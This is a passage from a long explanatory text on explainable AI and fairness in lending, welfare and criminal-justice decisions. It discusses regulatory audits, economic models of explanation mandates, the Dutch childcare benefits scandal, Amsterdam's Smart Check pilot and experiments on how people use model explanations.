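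The targeted audit also reduced accuracy, eliminating more than half of the complex model's advantage over the lender's five-variable formula. Blattner and colleagues call this loss small, but the audited model had the same error as a formula that used only a commercial credit score. Part of the loss was deliberate, because the regulator wanted minority applicants to have higher scores than their predicted defaults alone would justify.

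In a second test, the regulator worried about defaults in a recession. Blattner and colleagues added 50,000 people whom lenders had recently refused a card, and assumed they would all repay in good times but default in a recession. In the recession, the lender without an audit approved 64.8% of those who later defaulted. The share was 64.0% under a general summary, 63.5% under a targeted one and about 68% with either simple model. The type of summary mattered less here because the variables that predict default in general also predict it in a recession.

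### Explanations as a product feature

Mohammadi and colleagues make a different argument against requiring full explanations, based on competition between firms. They treat an explanation as a feature that customers value alongside quality and price. In their 2022 working paper, two firms sell a product that relies on AI, such as a loan, and a customer who buys from one of them gets

benefit = V + θq − p − t(1 − ξ)d

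V is the value of having the product at all, p is its price and q is its quality, which can include the AI's accuracy. θ measures how much the customer cares about quality, from 0 to 1. ξ is the level of explanation, from 0 for none to 1 for a full one. The distance d measures how badly a firm's kind of explanation suits the customer, and t measures how much a bad fit matters to them. For example, one customer may want a counterfactual, while another wants a comparison with the average applicant. The fit matters less as ξ rises, because a fuller explanation covers more of what each customer wants to know.

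If the product and price stay the same, more explanation can only help the customer. But firms respond to the rules by changing both. If the law requires ξ = 1, the last term disappears and the firms can no longer attract different customers by offering different levels of explanation. If they also offered the same quality, they would undercut each other until neither made a profit, so one firm offers a good product and the other a cheap, basic one.

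The working paper gives a solution for markets in which customers divide by quality. If quality q costs a firm βq², one firm chooses a quality of 2/(9β) and the other chooses zero. With β = 1/2,700 and amounts in euros, the better product has a quality of 600 and a price of €400, while the basic one has a price of €200. Two-thirds of customers buy the better product because its quality is worth at least the extra €200 to them. The other third buy the basic product, which is fully explained but whose maker spends nothing on improving its quality.

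The accepted version reaches a similar conclusion. Davis, in *Tepper School Study Finds Limited Explanations in AI Might Benefit Consumers*, reports that customers may prefer one or both firms to explain less than everything, because this encourages the firms to offer better products. But the working paper also describes a case where requiring more explanation can improve quality. Under an optional rule where only the better firm chooses to explain its decisions, that firm raises its quality as the required level of explanation rises if the two firms use different methods of explanation, but lowers it if they use the same method.

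The policy conclusion changed between the two versions. In the working paper, the policymaker maximises total welfare, which is firms' profits plus customers' benefits. Mandatory explanations often improved total welfare, although optional rules sometimes did just as well and an unregulated market could match both. In the version published in *Marketing Science* in 2025, *Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, the policymaker maximises consumer surplus, which leaves out profits. That version concludes that flexible rules are better than either full transparency or no regulation, so it is less favourable than the working paper to both strict mandates and an unregulated market. The goal matters because a higher price only moves money from customers to firms, which reduces consumer surplus but leaves total welfare unchanged.

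Both versions show that a full mandate can harm customers, not that it usually does. The working paper assumes that explanations cost nothing, do not reduce accuracy and do not reveal trade secrets. It also assumes that every customer buys from one of the two firms, so nobody is refused. That is reasonable for car insurance, where AI mostly affects the price, but it leaves out the people whom explanation laws mainly protect, such as applicants who cannot get a loan. It also doesn't fit a benefits office, since a claimant like Ben cannot take his claim to another office that explains its decisions better.

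### Firms that benefit from opacity

Organisations may also choose black boxes because they make misconduct harder to detect. In *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, the economists Xavier Lambin and Adrien Raizonville model a regulator that threatens firms with imperfect audits, and firms that decide how much to invest in making their algorithms explainable. If explainability doesn't affect the audit, firms invest in it voluntarily, because understanding their own algorithm makes it cheaper to comply. If explainability helps the regulator find violations, a firm may prefer to keep its algorithm opaque. Lambin and Raizonville conclude that regulators may then need to set a minimum standard of explainability.

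Suppose a lender can earn €2 million by breaking a rule and faces a fine of €10 million if the regulator finds out. With a readable model, the regulator has a 50% chance of finding the violation, so the expected fine is €5 million and the lender complies. With a black box, the chance is 10% and the expected fine is €1 million. The lender would then gain €1 million on average by breaking the rule, so it would choose the black box even if that model were less accurate or more expensive, as long as the extra cost stayed below €1 million. A fine of €30 million would remove the incentive, but only if the lender could pay it.

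This objection is serious for audits that rely on understanding a model, but less so for audits of its results. An auditor can calculate approval rates for each group without knowing how the model works. The summaries that Blattner and colleagues propose need only the model's inputs and scores. But if the model is opaque, the auditor still can't tell why a gap between groups exists, which a court may want to know.

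A firm can also cheat on an audit of results if it knows when it is being audited. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. A lender could in principle submit one model for testing and use another on its customers, so auditors would need records of real decisions as well as access to a test version.

### What an audit of results requires

*Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) compares three points at which a regulator can set rules for a lender's model. It can restrict the data or type of model before the lender trains it, test the finished model before the lender uses it, or judge the results afterwards. Regulators can rarely test human decisions in advance, because no loan officer could judge a million invented applicants. Testing a model before use can also prevent harm that a penalty for bad results cannot undo.

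Rules about results also punish bad luck. If many of a lender's customers default, the cause may be a reckless model or an unexpected recession. Blattner and colleagues add that lenders who fear such penalties may become too cautious, which would mean refusing more people who would have repaid. But testing every model in advance costs more than counting defaults, so Gillis and colleagues consider using bad results to decide which models to examine. A regulator could collect approval rates from all lenders and inspect models only at those with large gaps.

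Even measuring results can be difficult, because lenders see defaults only among people they approved, and employers never see how the candidates they rejected would have performed. Everyone in the credit-card test already had a card, so the test provides little evidence of how the audited models would treat a wider range of applicants. An organisation can get some of the missing data by approving a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse, though a lender would lose money on some of them. A benefits office can more easily ask caseworkers to check a random sample of refusals against the eligibility rules.

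Small organisations have too few cases to detect gaps between groups reliably. Suppose a lender receives 2,000 applications a year, 400 of them from a minority group, and approves about 80%. Chance alone can easily produce a difference of four percentage points in a year, so the lender could not reliably detect a gap as large as the 4.5 points in the credit-card test. With 20,000 applications, the margin of error would fall to about 1.4 points. Auditors also need to know who belongs to which group. Blattner and colleagues had to infer this from names and addresses, which puts some people in the wrong group.

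The regulator also has to be capable. Blattner and colleagues assume in their theory that the regulator knows how the data are distributed and can work out which variables capture her disagreement with the lender. That would take skilled staff and data from the lender, but Colorado's legislature budgeted for less than half a post to enforce its new law in the first year.

If a regulator does have the means, auditing can have an advantage over disclosure when people would exploit what they learn. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026) argues that regulators should inspect an algorithm themselves, instead of requiring disclosure to the people it affects, when three conditions hold. Those people have strong incentives to game the system, they can work out how their data affect the result, and the system measures something other than what it is meant to achieve.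 The essay cites credit scoring as an example that meets all three, and acknowledges that withholding the criteria has real drawbacks.

Under the third condition, Ana's benefits office has no reason for secrecy, because the income limit is itself the legal test. A claimant who actually earns less in order to qualify has met the rule. But a credit score only estimates whether someone will repay, and an applicant may be able to raise it without becoming a safer borrower. A lender could still tell applicants about facts such as a wrongly recorded payment, which give them little to exploit, and share the exact weights only with the auditor.

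Finally, an auditor who finds an unfair result needs a rule that forbids it. Since Regulation B was amended in July 2026, an American regulator who found an unintended approval gap of 4.5 points at a lender could not treat it as a violation of that regulation.

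## The case for not using AI in some decisions

A model can pass an audit and come with accurate explanations, yet still be the wrong way to make a decision. Robbins would keep opaque machine learning out of decisions that need an explanation. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to deciding what happens to people by predicting their futures, an objection that also applies to readable models.

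They call it predictive optimization when an organisation uses machine learning to predict something about an individual's future and bases a decision about that individual on the prediction. Ana's income limit doesn't count, because a legislature wrote the rule and a program applies it. If the office refuses Ben because a model predicts that he will probably be overpaid, that does count, however clearly the office explains the refusal.

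Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented American state that replaces its minimum driving age with a risk score. Neighbourhood and wealth predict accidents, so the state refuses more teenagers from poor areas. Some families move house to improve their scores, and parents can't plan because nobody knows when a child will qualify. A good explanation would tell a refused teenager that her address counted against her, but she still couldn't drive.

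The researchers identified 47 possible real examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and studied eight important ones, including COMPAS, the loan company Upstart's model and a tool that helps Allegheny County in Pennsylvania decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment. The researchers found some evidence for each of their seven objections in all eight systems, but in more than half of the 56 pairings of objection and system, the evidence was partial or circumstantial. The study therefore shows that the faults are common, but not how much harm each one does in a particular system.

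### Faults that an explanation leaves in place

A correct prediction can lead to a bad decision. A college's model may rightly rate a student as likely to drop out, but extra tutoring won't keep her if the reason is that she is moving to another city. Sometimes the decision also changes the outcome. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that setting higher bail, the money a defendant must put up to await trial at home, can make reoffending more likely. A SHAP table could show why the model rated the student or the defendant as it did, but not what would help them. Finding that out requires comparing people who got help with similar people who didn't.

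A model may also predict the wrong thing. Optum's ImpactPro selects patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs, as a substitute for their need for care. But patients with poor access to health care can be very ill and still cost little. If a hospital told patients what the score measures, they could at least object to it. A list of the factors behind the cost prediction would be less useful, since every item could be accurate while the target was wrong. The remedy is to change the target, but a better one doesn't always exist. For example, courts can count arrests but not crimes, and arrest records exaggerate differences between groups when the police watch some more closely than others.

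Other models fail because they are used in places that differ from where their training data came from. The Public Safety Assessment, another tool for American courts, is based on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so its thresholds lead courts to detain too many people. Reading a model can occasionally expose a related fault, as it did with the pneumonia patients who had asthma, but a court needs local results to measure how far off the thresholds are.

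Some events are also hard to predict from any record. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which people with little or no legal expertise predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. In another, machine learning models given thousands of facts about each child in a long-running survey predicted the children's later circumstances about as well as simple formulas with a few variables. Newer models may get more out of the same data, but an impulsive crime leaves no evidence beforehand. An explanation could state this uncertainty, which would help a judge decide how much weight to give the score but would not make the score more accurate.

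Finally, unequal errors between groups can be unavoidable. Suppose two groups have 100 people each, and 50 people in the first will reoffend but only 20 in the second. In each group, a model labels 80% of future reoffenders high-risk, and 80% of the people it labels high-risk do reoffend. The model then wrongly labels 10 of the 50 people who won't reoffend in the first group (20%), but only 4 of the 80 in the second (5%).

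| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled high-risk | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled wrongly | 10 | 4 |
| Share of harmless people labelled wrongly | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The label is equally reliable in both groups, but someone in the first group who would not reoffend is four times as likely to get it. To remove that difference, the court would have to accept a label that is less reliable in one group or identifies a smaller share of that group's reoffenders. The court can explain which kind of equality it chose, but explaining the choice doesn't make it possible to have every kind at once. Wang and colleagues regard the choice as political.

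### Where explanations help and where they backfire

Explanations do address the objection that people can't challenge mistakes. Wang and colleagues think people need reasons, access to their data, details of the model and a working appeals process. None of the eight systems seemed to offer enough of this. Providing it takes staff, but developers promise that their systems will reduce the need for staff. Upstart, for example, advertises that it automates about three-quarters of its loan decisions. The objection weakens the claim that these systems are efficient more than it weakens the case for using them, because a lender might reasonably keep an accurate model even if appeals used up the savings.

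The remaining fault is that people adapt to whatever an organisation measures, and explanations can make this worse. The COMPAS questionnaire includes an item on whether defendants agree that "a hungry person has a right to steal". A defendant who learns that the answer matters can give a more favourable one.

Wang and colleagues want developers to prove that a system avoids these faults, instead of leaving critics to prove harm. They don't conclude that every such system is wrong. They want stronger proof when a government makes the decision, people can't go elsewhere, the consequences are severe, or the decision imposes a burden such as detention. In their 2023 draft they called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate", but in the abstract of the 2024 journal version they argue instead that its problems cause it to "fail on its own terms".

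### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Wang and colleagues present the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a failure of contestability and write that an algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents of fraud. Other counts range from about 26,000 to nearly 35,000. The algorithm was only one cause of the scandal, which brought down the Dutch government in January 2021.

The Dutch tax authorities introduced a risk model in 2013. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), it scored childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. One input was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and Dutch News' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reports Amnesty's finding that applicants without Dutch citizenship received higher scores. The model therefore helped determine whom officials investigated and directed them disproportionately towards foreigners.

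Officials also discriminated without the model. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated after several dozen people complained. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, reports that the tax authorities had illegally recorded which Dutch citizens held a second nationality. Officials then accused families of fraud and demanded that they repay their allowances in full, often tens of thousands of euros.

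The rules and the way officials interpreted them made these accusations ruinous. The European AI & Society Fund's *How AI-driven welfare systems are deepening inequality and poverty across Europe* describes harsh policies, rigid interpretations of the law and ruthless recovery of money. Families lost their homes, and some parents lost their jobs or divorced. The wrongful accusations went back to 2005, eight years before the risk model was introduced, so the model cannot have caused them all.

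Explanations would have helped some of these parents. A mother who learned that her nationality had raised her score could have complained of discrimination, and one whose records were wrong could have corrected them. But neither an explanation nor a better model would have changed the demand for full repayment. If officials had chosen families at random, the harm would have been spread more evenly between nationalities but would have been no less severe.

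### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes when it began designing a welfare system called Smart Check in 2019. Caseworkers were flagging about 7% of cases for investigation, and more than half of the investigations found nothing wrong. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a larger share of faulty applications. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

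Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, one of the readable models described earlier. It used 15 inputs, including a person's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses, but not gender, nationality or age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. An investigator would look into anyone who scored above 0.56, and could demand bank statements or visit the person's home.

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than citizens, and men 14% more often than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the following results for the original model.

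| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of sound applications | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Dutch applicants fared worse under the model by the last measure. The city chose to equalise the second measure, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It weighted past cases in training by the applicant's nationality, which nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western nationals but widened a gap between full-time parents and everybody else. Internal tests suggested that the corrected model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

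The city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check in a mid-2023 pilot. Investigations went up instead of down, and the share that found a problem barely changed. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than foreigners.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to the training data, in which more than half of the cases deserved investigation, far more than among ordinary applicants. The threshold was therefore too low, and the city could have raised it. The reversed bias is harder to explain, although chance may have contributed. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of 800 men, a rate 22% higher among 800 women would mean 26 more mistakes, which chance alone could produce. The accounts also differ on the comparison with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person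 reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening, so there was no direct comparison.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The project manager had wanted another twelve months to improve the model. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the city's Algorithm Register was last changed in September 2025. It lists the system as out of use but still includes the claim that it selects applications better than staff do.

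Readability helped journalists, who could invent an applicant and see exactly how each input affected the score. But the city found the bias by counting mistakes in each group, not by reading the model.

An explanation also could not answer the objections of the city's Participation Council, a group of benefit recipients and advocates that opposed the project from the start. Its members argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected to using past data to judge behaviour that nobody can predict. That objection applies less to Smart Check than to COMPAS, because Smart Check estimated whether an application already contained an error, which an investigator could check.

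### Why organisations stop

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 systems that critics wanted to end. Organisations had abandoned 24 of them in at least one place. The researchers chose publicly well-documented cases, so the figures do not show how often such campaigns succeed overall. Most of the abandoned systems ended because an organisation chose to stop. Few organisations gave reasons, but those that did usually mentioned harm.

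Organisations often stopped using AI tools after outside pressure. Oregon had been piloting a model of child maltreatment risk for four years, and dropped it two weeks after an Associated Press story about a similar tool. Audits that exposed unequal error rates also persuaded organisations to stop. Court cases took much longer. After Idaho cut people's home care, their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to reach a settlement.

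Companies withdrew consumer products faster than governments withdrew systems that made decisions about people, who often didn't know an algorithm was involved. Disclosing such systems can help even when an explanation would not fix the model. Missouri published its plan for a home-care algorithm in advance. Legal aid groups, researchers and nurses then estimated its effects on 1,200 patients, and the state abandoned the algorithm before it could cut anyone's care.

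Johnson and colleagues found that, in most cases, organisations that stopped using an AI system did not reconsider its earlier decisions. Employers did not screen rejected applications again, and agencies did not reopen child welfare cases. Britain was an exception. Exam boards there replaced the grades an algorithm had assigned in 2020 with teachers' assessments. The Netherlands paid €30,000 to each family in the benefits scandal. Vendors can also continue selling their products elsewhere. PredPol, which sold crime predictions to American police, changed its name to Geolitica a month after Los Angeles stopped using its product.

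Amsterdam was unusual because its own test led it to stop before the system had affected many people. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, describes another municipality that gave up an algorithm after an evaluation found it could not use the system responsibly. In May 2026, a Dutch commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times.

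### What people would decide instead

When an organisation drops a model, people usually go back to making the decisions, and they may make them less accurately or less fairly than the model did. The accuracy and fairness of their decisions are the human baseline. Amsterdam dropped its model and returned to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that returning to them was also a choice. The city promised a report on the caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

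The best-known evidence for this reply comes from American bail hearings, where judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used several hundred thousand New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. They trained a model to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court, and simulated using its predictions to decide who went home. With the same number of people in jail, failures to appear would have fallen by about 25%. Alternatively, the city could have jailed about 42% fewer people without any more failures to appear.

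The researchers could not observe whether jailed defendants would have come to court. They dealt with this partly by comparing strict and lenient judges, who received similar cases. They started with the defendants a lenient judge had released, whose behaviour was known, and let the model choose which of them to jail until the overall jailing rate matched a strict judge's. They also found that the model could reduce racial disparities in jailing while keeping most of its advantage.

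The New York result is only one comparison, and it comes from a simulation, so it doesn't show what judges would do with the model's advice. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which the Allegheny tool's recommendations treated Black and white families more unequally than the earlier process had. The baseline therefore has to be measured for each decision. But if the New York result held in practice, refusing to use predictions would keep thousands of people in jail for no benefit.

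### A different policy

Critics reply that this comparison takes the existing policy for granted. With both the judges and the model, jail was the response to the risk that someone would miss a hearing. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which reminders alone reduced missed court dates. Some defendants miss court because they can't afford to take time off work, and a more accurate prediction doesn't solve that problem. More than 100 civil rights groups have gone further and called for an end to pretrial detention.

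Wang and colleagues make a similar criticism of an earlier proposal by Kleinberg and other economists to use predictions of death to decide who gets a new hip or knee. The economists calculated that postponing surgery for the riskiest 10% of patients would avoid 10,512 operations on people who would die within a year. It would also delay surgery for 38,533 people who would survive the year, almost four for each operation avoided. The predictions also don't show who would benefit most from surgery, or how much risk a patient in pain is willing to take.

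Some decisions can use broad categories instead of AI. When Covid-19 vaccines were scarce, American states gave priority to groups such as older people and health workers. Age was a good predictor of risk, while health workers got priority partly as a reward for the danger they had faced. People could see when their turn would come and argue about the order. University places or research grants could also be awarded by lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, since small differences in predicted success mean little there. Wang and colleagues accept that a lottery would be a poor way to set bail.

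Amsterdam could change its policy to treat honest mistakes less harshly. In a 2024 draft letter to the city council, the city proposed lower fines, a clearer distinction between mistakes and deliberate abuse, and fewer cases for each caseworker. A second person would continue to check every decision on an application. These measures would reduce the harm from a wrongful suspicion, whether a person or a model raised it, but national law limits how lenient the city can be.

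De Zwart suggested using the technology instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. A mistake would then result in an unnecessary letter rather than an investigation, though the city would still be examining people's data without being asked.

These alternatives weaken the bail study's case for using a model only if somebody adopts them. A court that sends reminders must still decide what to do with defendants who are likely to flee, and it could use a model for those cases. If a court drops the model and changes nothing else, defendants still face jail, and the same judges decide who goes there.

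## Whether explanations make decisions fairer

Organisations that keep using a model often expect explanations to make its decisions fairer. Explanations could help staff override biased advice, developers find and remove bias, refused applicants appeal, and regulators detect discrimination. In an experiment with biased advice, explanations changed people's decisions but did not make those decisions more accurate.

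### Staff who correct an AI

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) tested whether explanations help people correct a biased system. They recruited 600 people online and asked each of them to decide whether 14 short biographies belonged to professors or teachers. Recruiters face a similar task when they search the internet for candidates, and someone the software misclassifies may never see the job advertisement.

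An AI recommended an answer for every biography. Six of its 14 recommendations were wrong, and all six errors matched stereotypes. It labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors. Participants earned a small bonus for every correct answer.

One group of participants saw only the recommendations. A second group also saw highlighted words relevant to the task, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd". A third group instead saw highlighted words associated with gender, such as "husband" and "wife" or, less obviously, "dance" and "engineering". The recommendations were the same for everyone, because the researchers trained two models on separate vocabularies and picked biographies on which the two agreed. Both models were simple enough for the highlighting to be accurate.

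Participants without explanations were right 59.5% of the time. Those who saw task-relevant words were right 56.9% of the time, and those who saw gendered words 58.0%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 57%.

The explanations did change the gap in mistakes between men and women. Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of women professors for teachers but only 21.9% of men professors, a gap of about 19 percentage points. Explanations based on gendered words halved this gap to 9.7 points, while those based on task-relevant words widened it. Participants without explanations also mistook 58.9% of men teachers for professors, compared with 39.9% of women teachers. Gendered words narrowed this gap too, and task-relevant words widened it.

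Seeing gendered words narrowed the gaps but did not help participants recognise wrong recommendations. People who saw these words became more likely to override the AI when it called a woman a teacher, whether or not she was one. They also wrongly labelled slightly more male professors as teachers. People who saw task-relevant words became more willing to accept that a man was a professor, whether or not he was.

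By design, all the AI's mistakes in the experiment matched stereotypes, so anyone who overrode stereotypical advice was bound to narrow the gaps. In practice, a model may use gender to compensate for a bias in the data, or may treat women worse without using gender. The invented lender's formula, for example, disadvantages foreign-born applicants through length of residence, a factor that looks relevant. A loan officer who reacted like the participants would become more likely to accept the formula's refusals of these applicants.

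Schoeffer and colleagues don't claim that their findings apply to every system. Their participants were not recruiters, and each saw only one kind of highlighting, whereas a real explanation may highlight both relevant and gendered words.

Staff also need the power to act on an explanation. Recruiting News Network's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI Generated Decisions* describes a large German bank that researchers followed from 2019 to 2025. An AI system made loan decisions by itself and gave loan officers a few bullet points to explain each refusal. The officers had to justify the decisions to customers but couldn't change them, so even a perfect explanation could not have helped them make a fairer decision.

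### Choosing not to look

Some people avoid explanations that might make a profitable decision uncomfortable. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), people acted as loan officers for a private American lender making real $10,000 loans. The study had 2,512 participants, according to *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026). Participants compared pairs of unemployed borrowers. In each pair, the AI put one borrower's chance of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI or treat the two borrowers equally, and could choose whether to see an explanation of its prediction.

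Some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others received a dollar if the borrower repaid. Overall, about 80% chose to see the prediction but only about 45% the explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. People whose bonus depended on repayment were keener than the others to see the prediction but more likely to avoid the explanation, by 8.8 percentage points according to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the study.

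People avoided explanations most when they knew that race and gender might come up. When Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, the difference between the two bonus schemes almost disappeared. This suggests that people were avoiding evidence of discrimination rather than extra reading.

Participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards an equal allocation of loans when an explanation showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk. Altiorem gives this as a relative increase of 40.6%, which implies that the share of participants who moved towards an equal allocation rose from about 18% to about 26%, so most still did not do so.

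Outsiders disapproved of participants who avoided learning about bias. Chan let third parties fine participants who had a stake in repayment and accepted a biased recommendation. The fines averaged 13.3% of earnings and were 51% higher for participants who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender affected the recommendation.

A second experiment found that people also skip explanations because they misjudge how useful explanations are. Participants assessed a loan that the AI had labelled high-risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. They stated how much they would pay to learn whether that gap was the reason. Chan then told them that the borrower had spent the two years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because participants should now give the label little weight if it was based on the gap. Yet the amount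 they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose only when Chan guided them through the reasoning, and then by 23.7%.

The participants were online volunteers with a dollar at stake. Professional loan officers have larger bonuses, but they also have legal duties and colleagues who may check their work. If the result carries over to them, an organisation that pays staff for repaid loans and makes explanations optional should expect staff to ignore the explanations that matter most for fairness. It could display explanations automatically, but the professor experiment suggests that staff would then react to the words they saw without getting better at spotting mistakes.

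### Developers who look for bias

Developers have more time than a loan officer and can change the model itself. A common approach is to use an explanation tool to find the inputs that contribute most to a gap between groups and remove them. FinRegLab, an American non-profit research organisation, tested this approach with researchers at Stanford. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) report in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* that seven technology companies took part and the team also tested open-source tools such as SHAP and LIME. The models predicted default from a representative sample of American credit records covering 2009 to 2017.

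Companies listed the ten inputs that contributed most to disparities in each model. Two of the proposed remedies involved dropping some of these inputs and retraining the model. The retrained models were not significantly fairer, and many predicted default much less accurately.

A likely reason is that other inputs contain much of the same information. Suppose the invented lender dropped years at current address because it lowers foreign-born applicants' scores. A retrained model could rely more on the age of an applicant's oldest bank account, which also tends to be low for recent arrivals. The gap would remain, and the model would lose any information about repayment that only years at current address provided.

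Tools that searched automatically through many alternative models did better. One of them, which the researchers built themselves, trained a model to maximise

predictive performance − λ × gap between the groups' average scores

where λ sets how much the gap matters. Running the search with different values of λ gives the lender a menu of models, from the most accurate to the most equal. Nobody needs to know which input causes the gap. The alternatives also worked on a new set of applicants with a different composition, although no single tool was best for every model and every measure of fairness. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) concludes that the most powerful ways to manage fairness did not necessarily begin with explaining the model.

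The test is stronger evidence against deleting inputs mechanically than against explanations in general. The companies dropped only a few inputs each. The data provider had also masked the descriptions of some inputs, so companies could make less use of what they knew about lending (Blattner, Stark and colleagues 2023, full report). A developer who knows what an input means may notice a fault that a ranked list doesn't reveal, as researchers did with the pneumonia network and asthma.

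FinRegLab found that American lenders were reluctant to use some of the automated tools, which need data on race or gender, because they were unsure whether the law allowed it. They now have less reason to take that legal risk, because since July 2026 Regulation B has no longer made them liable for unintended disparities.

### Whether simpler models are fairer

A lender could instead use a readable model, so that anyone could see which inputs disadvantage a group. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan argue in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2019) that this can make decisions less fair, because a simple model ignores details that would help some members of the disadvantaged group.

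Suppose a lender has 200 applicants, half of them born abroad, and can make 100 loans. An applicant's chance of repaying depends only on how long they have lived at their address and whether they have missed a payment.

| Applicants | Chance of repaying | Born locally | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long residence, clean record | 95% | 60 | 20 |
| Short residence, clean record | 90% | 20 | 30 |
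| Long residence, missed payment | 60% | 6 | 14 |
| Short residence, missed payment | 50% | 14 | 36 |

The simplest rule uses only length of residence and approves the 100 people who have lived at their address for a long time. The lender can expect 88 of them to repay, and 34 of the 100 were born abroad.

Under a slightly more detailed rule, the lender also checks the payment records of short-term residents. The 50 with clean records repay 90% of the time, compared with an average of 88% for long-term residents, so the lender approves those 50 first. It then draws lots among the long-term residents for the remaining 50 loans. On average, 89 of the 100 borrowers repay and 47 were born abroad. The extra check therefore benefits both the lender and the foreign-born applicants.

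Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that, under their assumptions, for every simple rule there is a more complex one that is both more accurate and more favourable to the disadvantaged group. A simple rule here is roughly one that gives the same score to people who differ in ways that affect repayment.

They also prove that simplicity gives the lender a reason to discriminate. Among long-term residents, about 92% of those born locally would repay, compared with 81% of those born abroad, because more of the foreign-born have missed a payment. A lender that looked only at residence could predict repayment better by also asking where applicants were born. If it also looked at everyone's payment record, birthplace would not improve its predictions.

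The proof does not show that the most accurate model is the fairest. If the lender considered both facts for everyone, it would approve all 80 long-term residents with clean records and allocate the other 20 loans by lottery among short-term residents with clean records. It could then expect 94 repayments, the most of any rule, but only 32 loans would go to people born abroad, two fewer than under the simplest rule.

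| Rule | Expected repayments | Loans to people born abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Residence only | 88 | 34 |
| Residence, plus payment record for short-term residents | 89 | 47 |
| Both facts for everyone | 94 | 32 |

A lender that cares only about repayment would choose the last rule, so foreign-born applicants gain from complexity only if somebody looks for a rule that helps them. The theorem also assumes group membership makes no difference once the lender knows everything else that matters, which fails if, for example, credit agencies miss the payments that immigrants made in their previous country. And it assumes the lender knows each type of applicant's true chance of repaying. With limited and noisy data, an extra detail may make its estimates worse, as Semenova and colleagues' work on noise suggests.

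Results from real loans are mixed. In FinRegLab's test, the more complex models generally had smaller disparities than the simpler ones and also predicted default better. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, found the opposite with 20,000 applications to an online lender in Southern Europe. The comparison uses AUC, the measure of ranking accuracy described earlier, and the disparate-impact ratio, a disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by that of other applicants.

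A readable model had an AUC of 0.734 and a ratio of 0.67, although it used no sensitive data. A neural network was more accurate, with an AUC of 0.792, but its ratio was lower, at 0.58. Alcarva then applied adversarial debiasing, a training method that penalises a model when a second model can guess people's group from its output. The resulting model beat the readable one on both measures, with an AUC of 0.765 and a ratio of 0.84. As in FinRegLab's test, aiming directly for a smaller gap worked, while using a simpler or more complex model did not guarantee one.

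### Appeals

An applicant who appeals a refusal needs evidence that the decision was wrong. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that some legal scholars think this is why people have a right to an explanation. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that the usual explanation methods don't provide such evidence.

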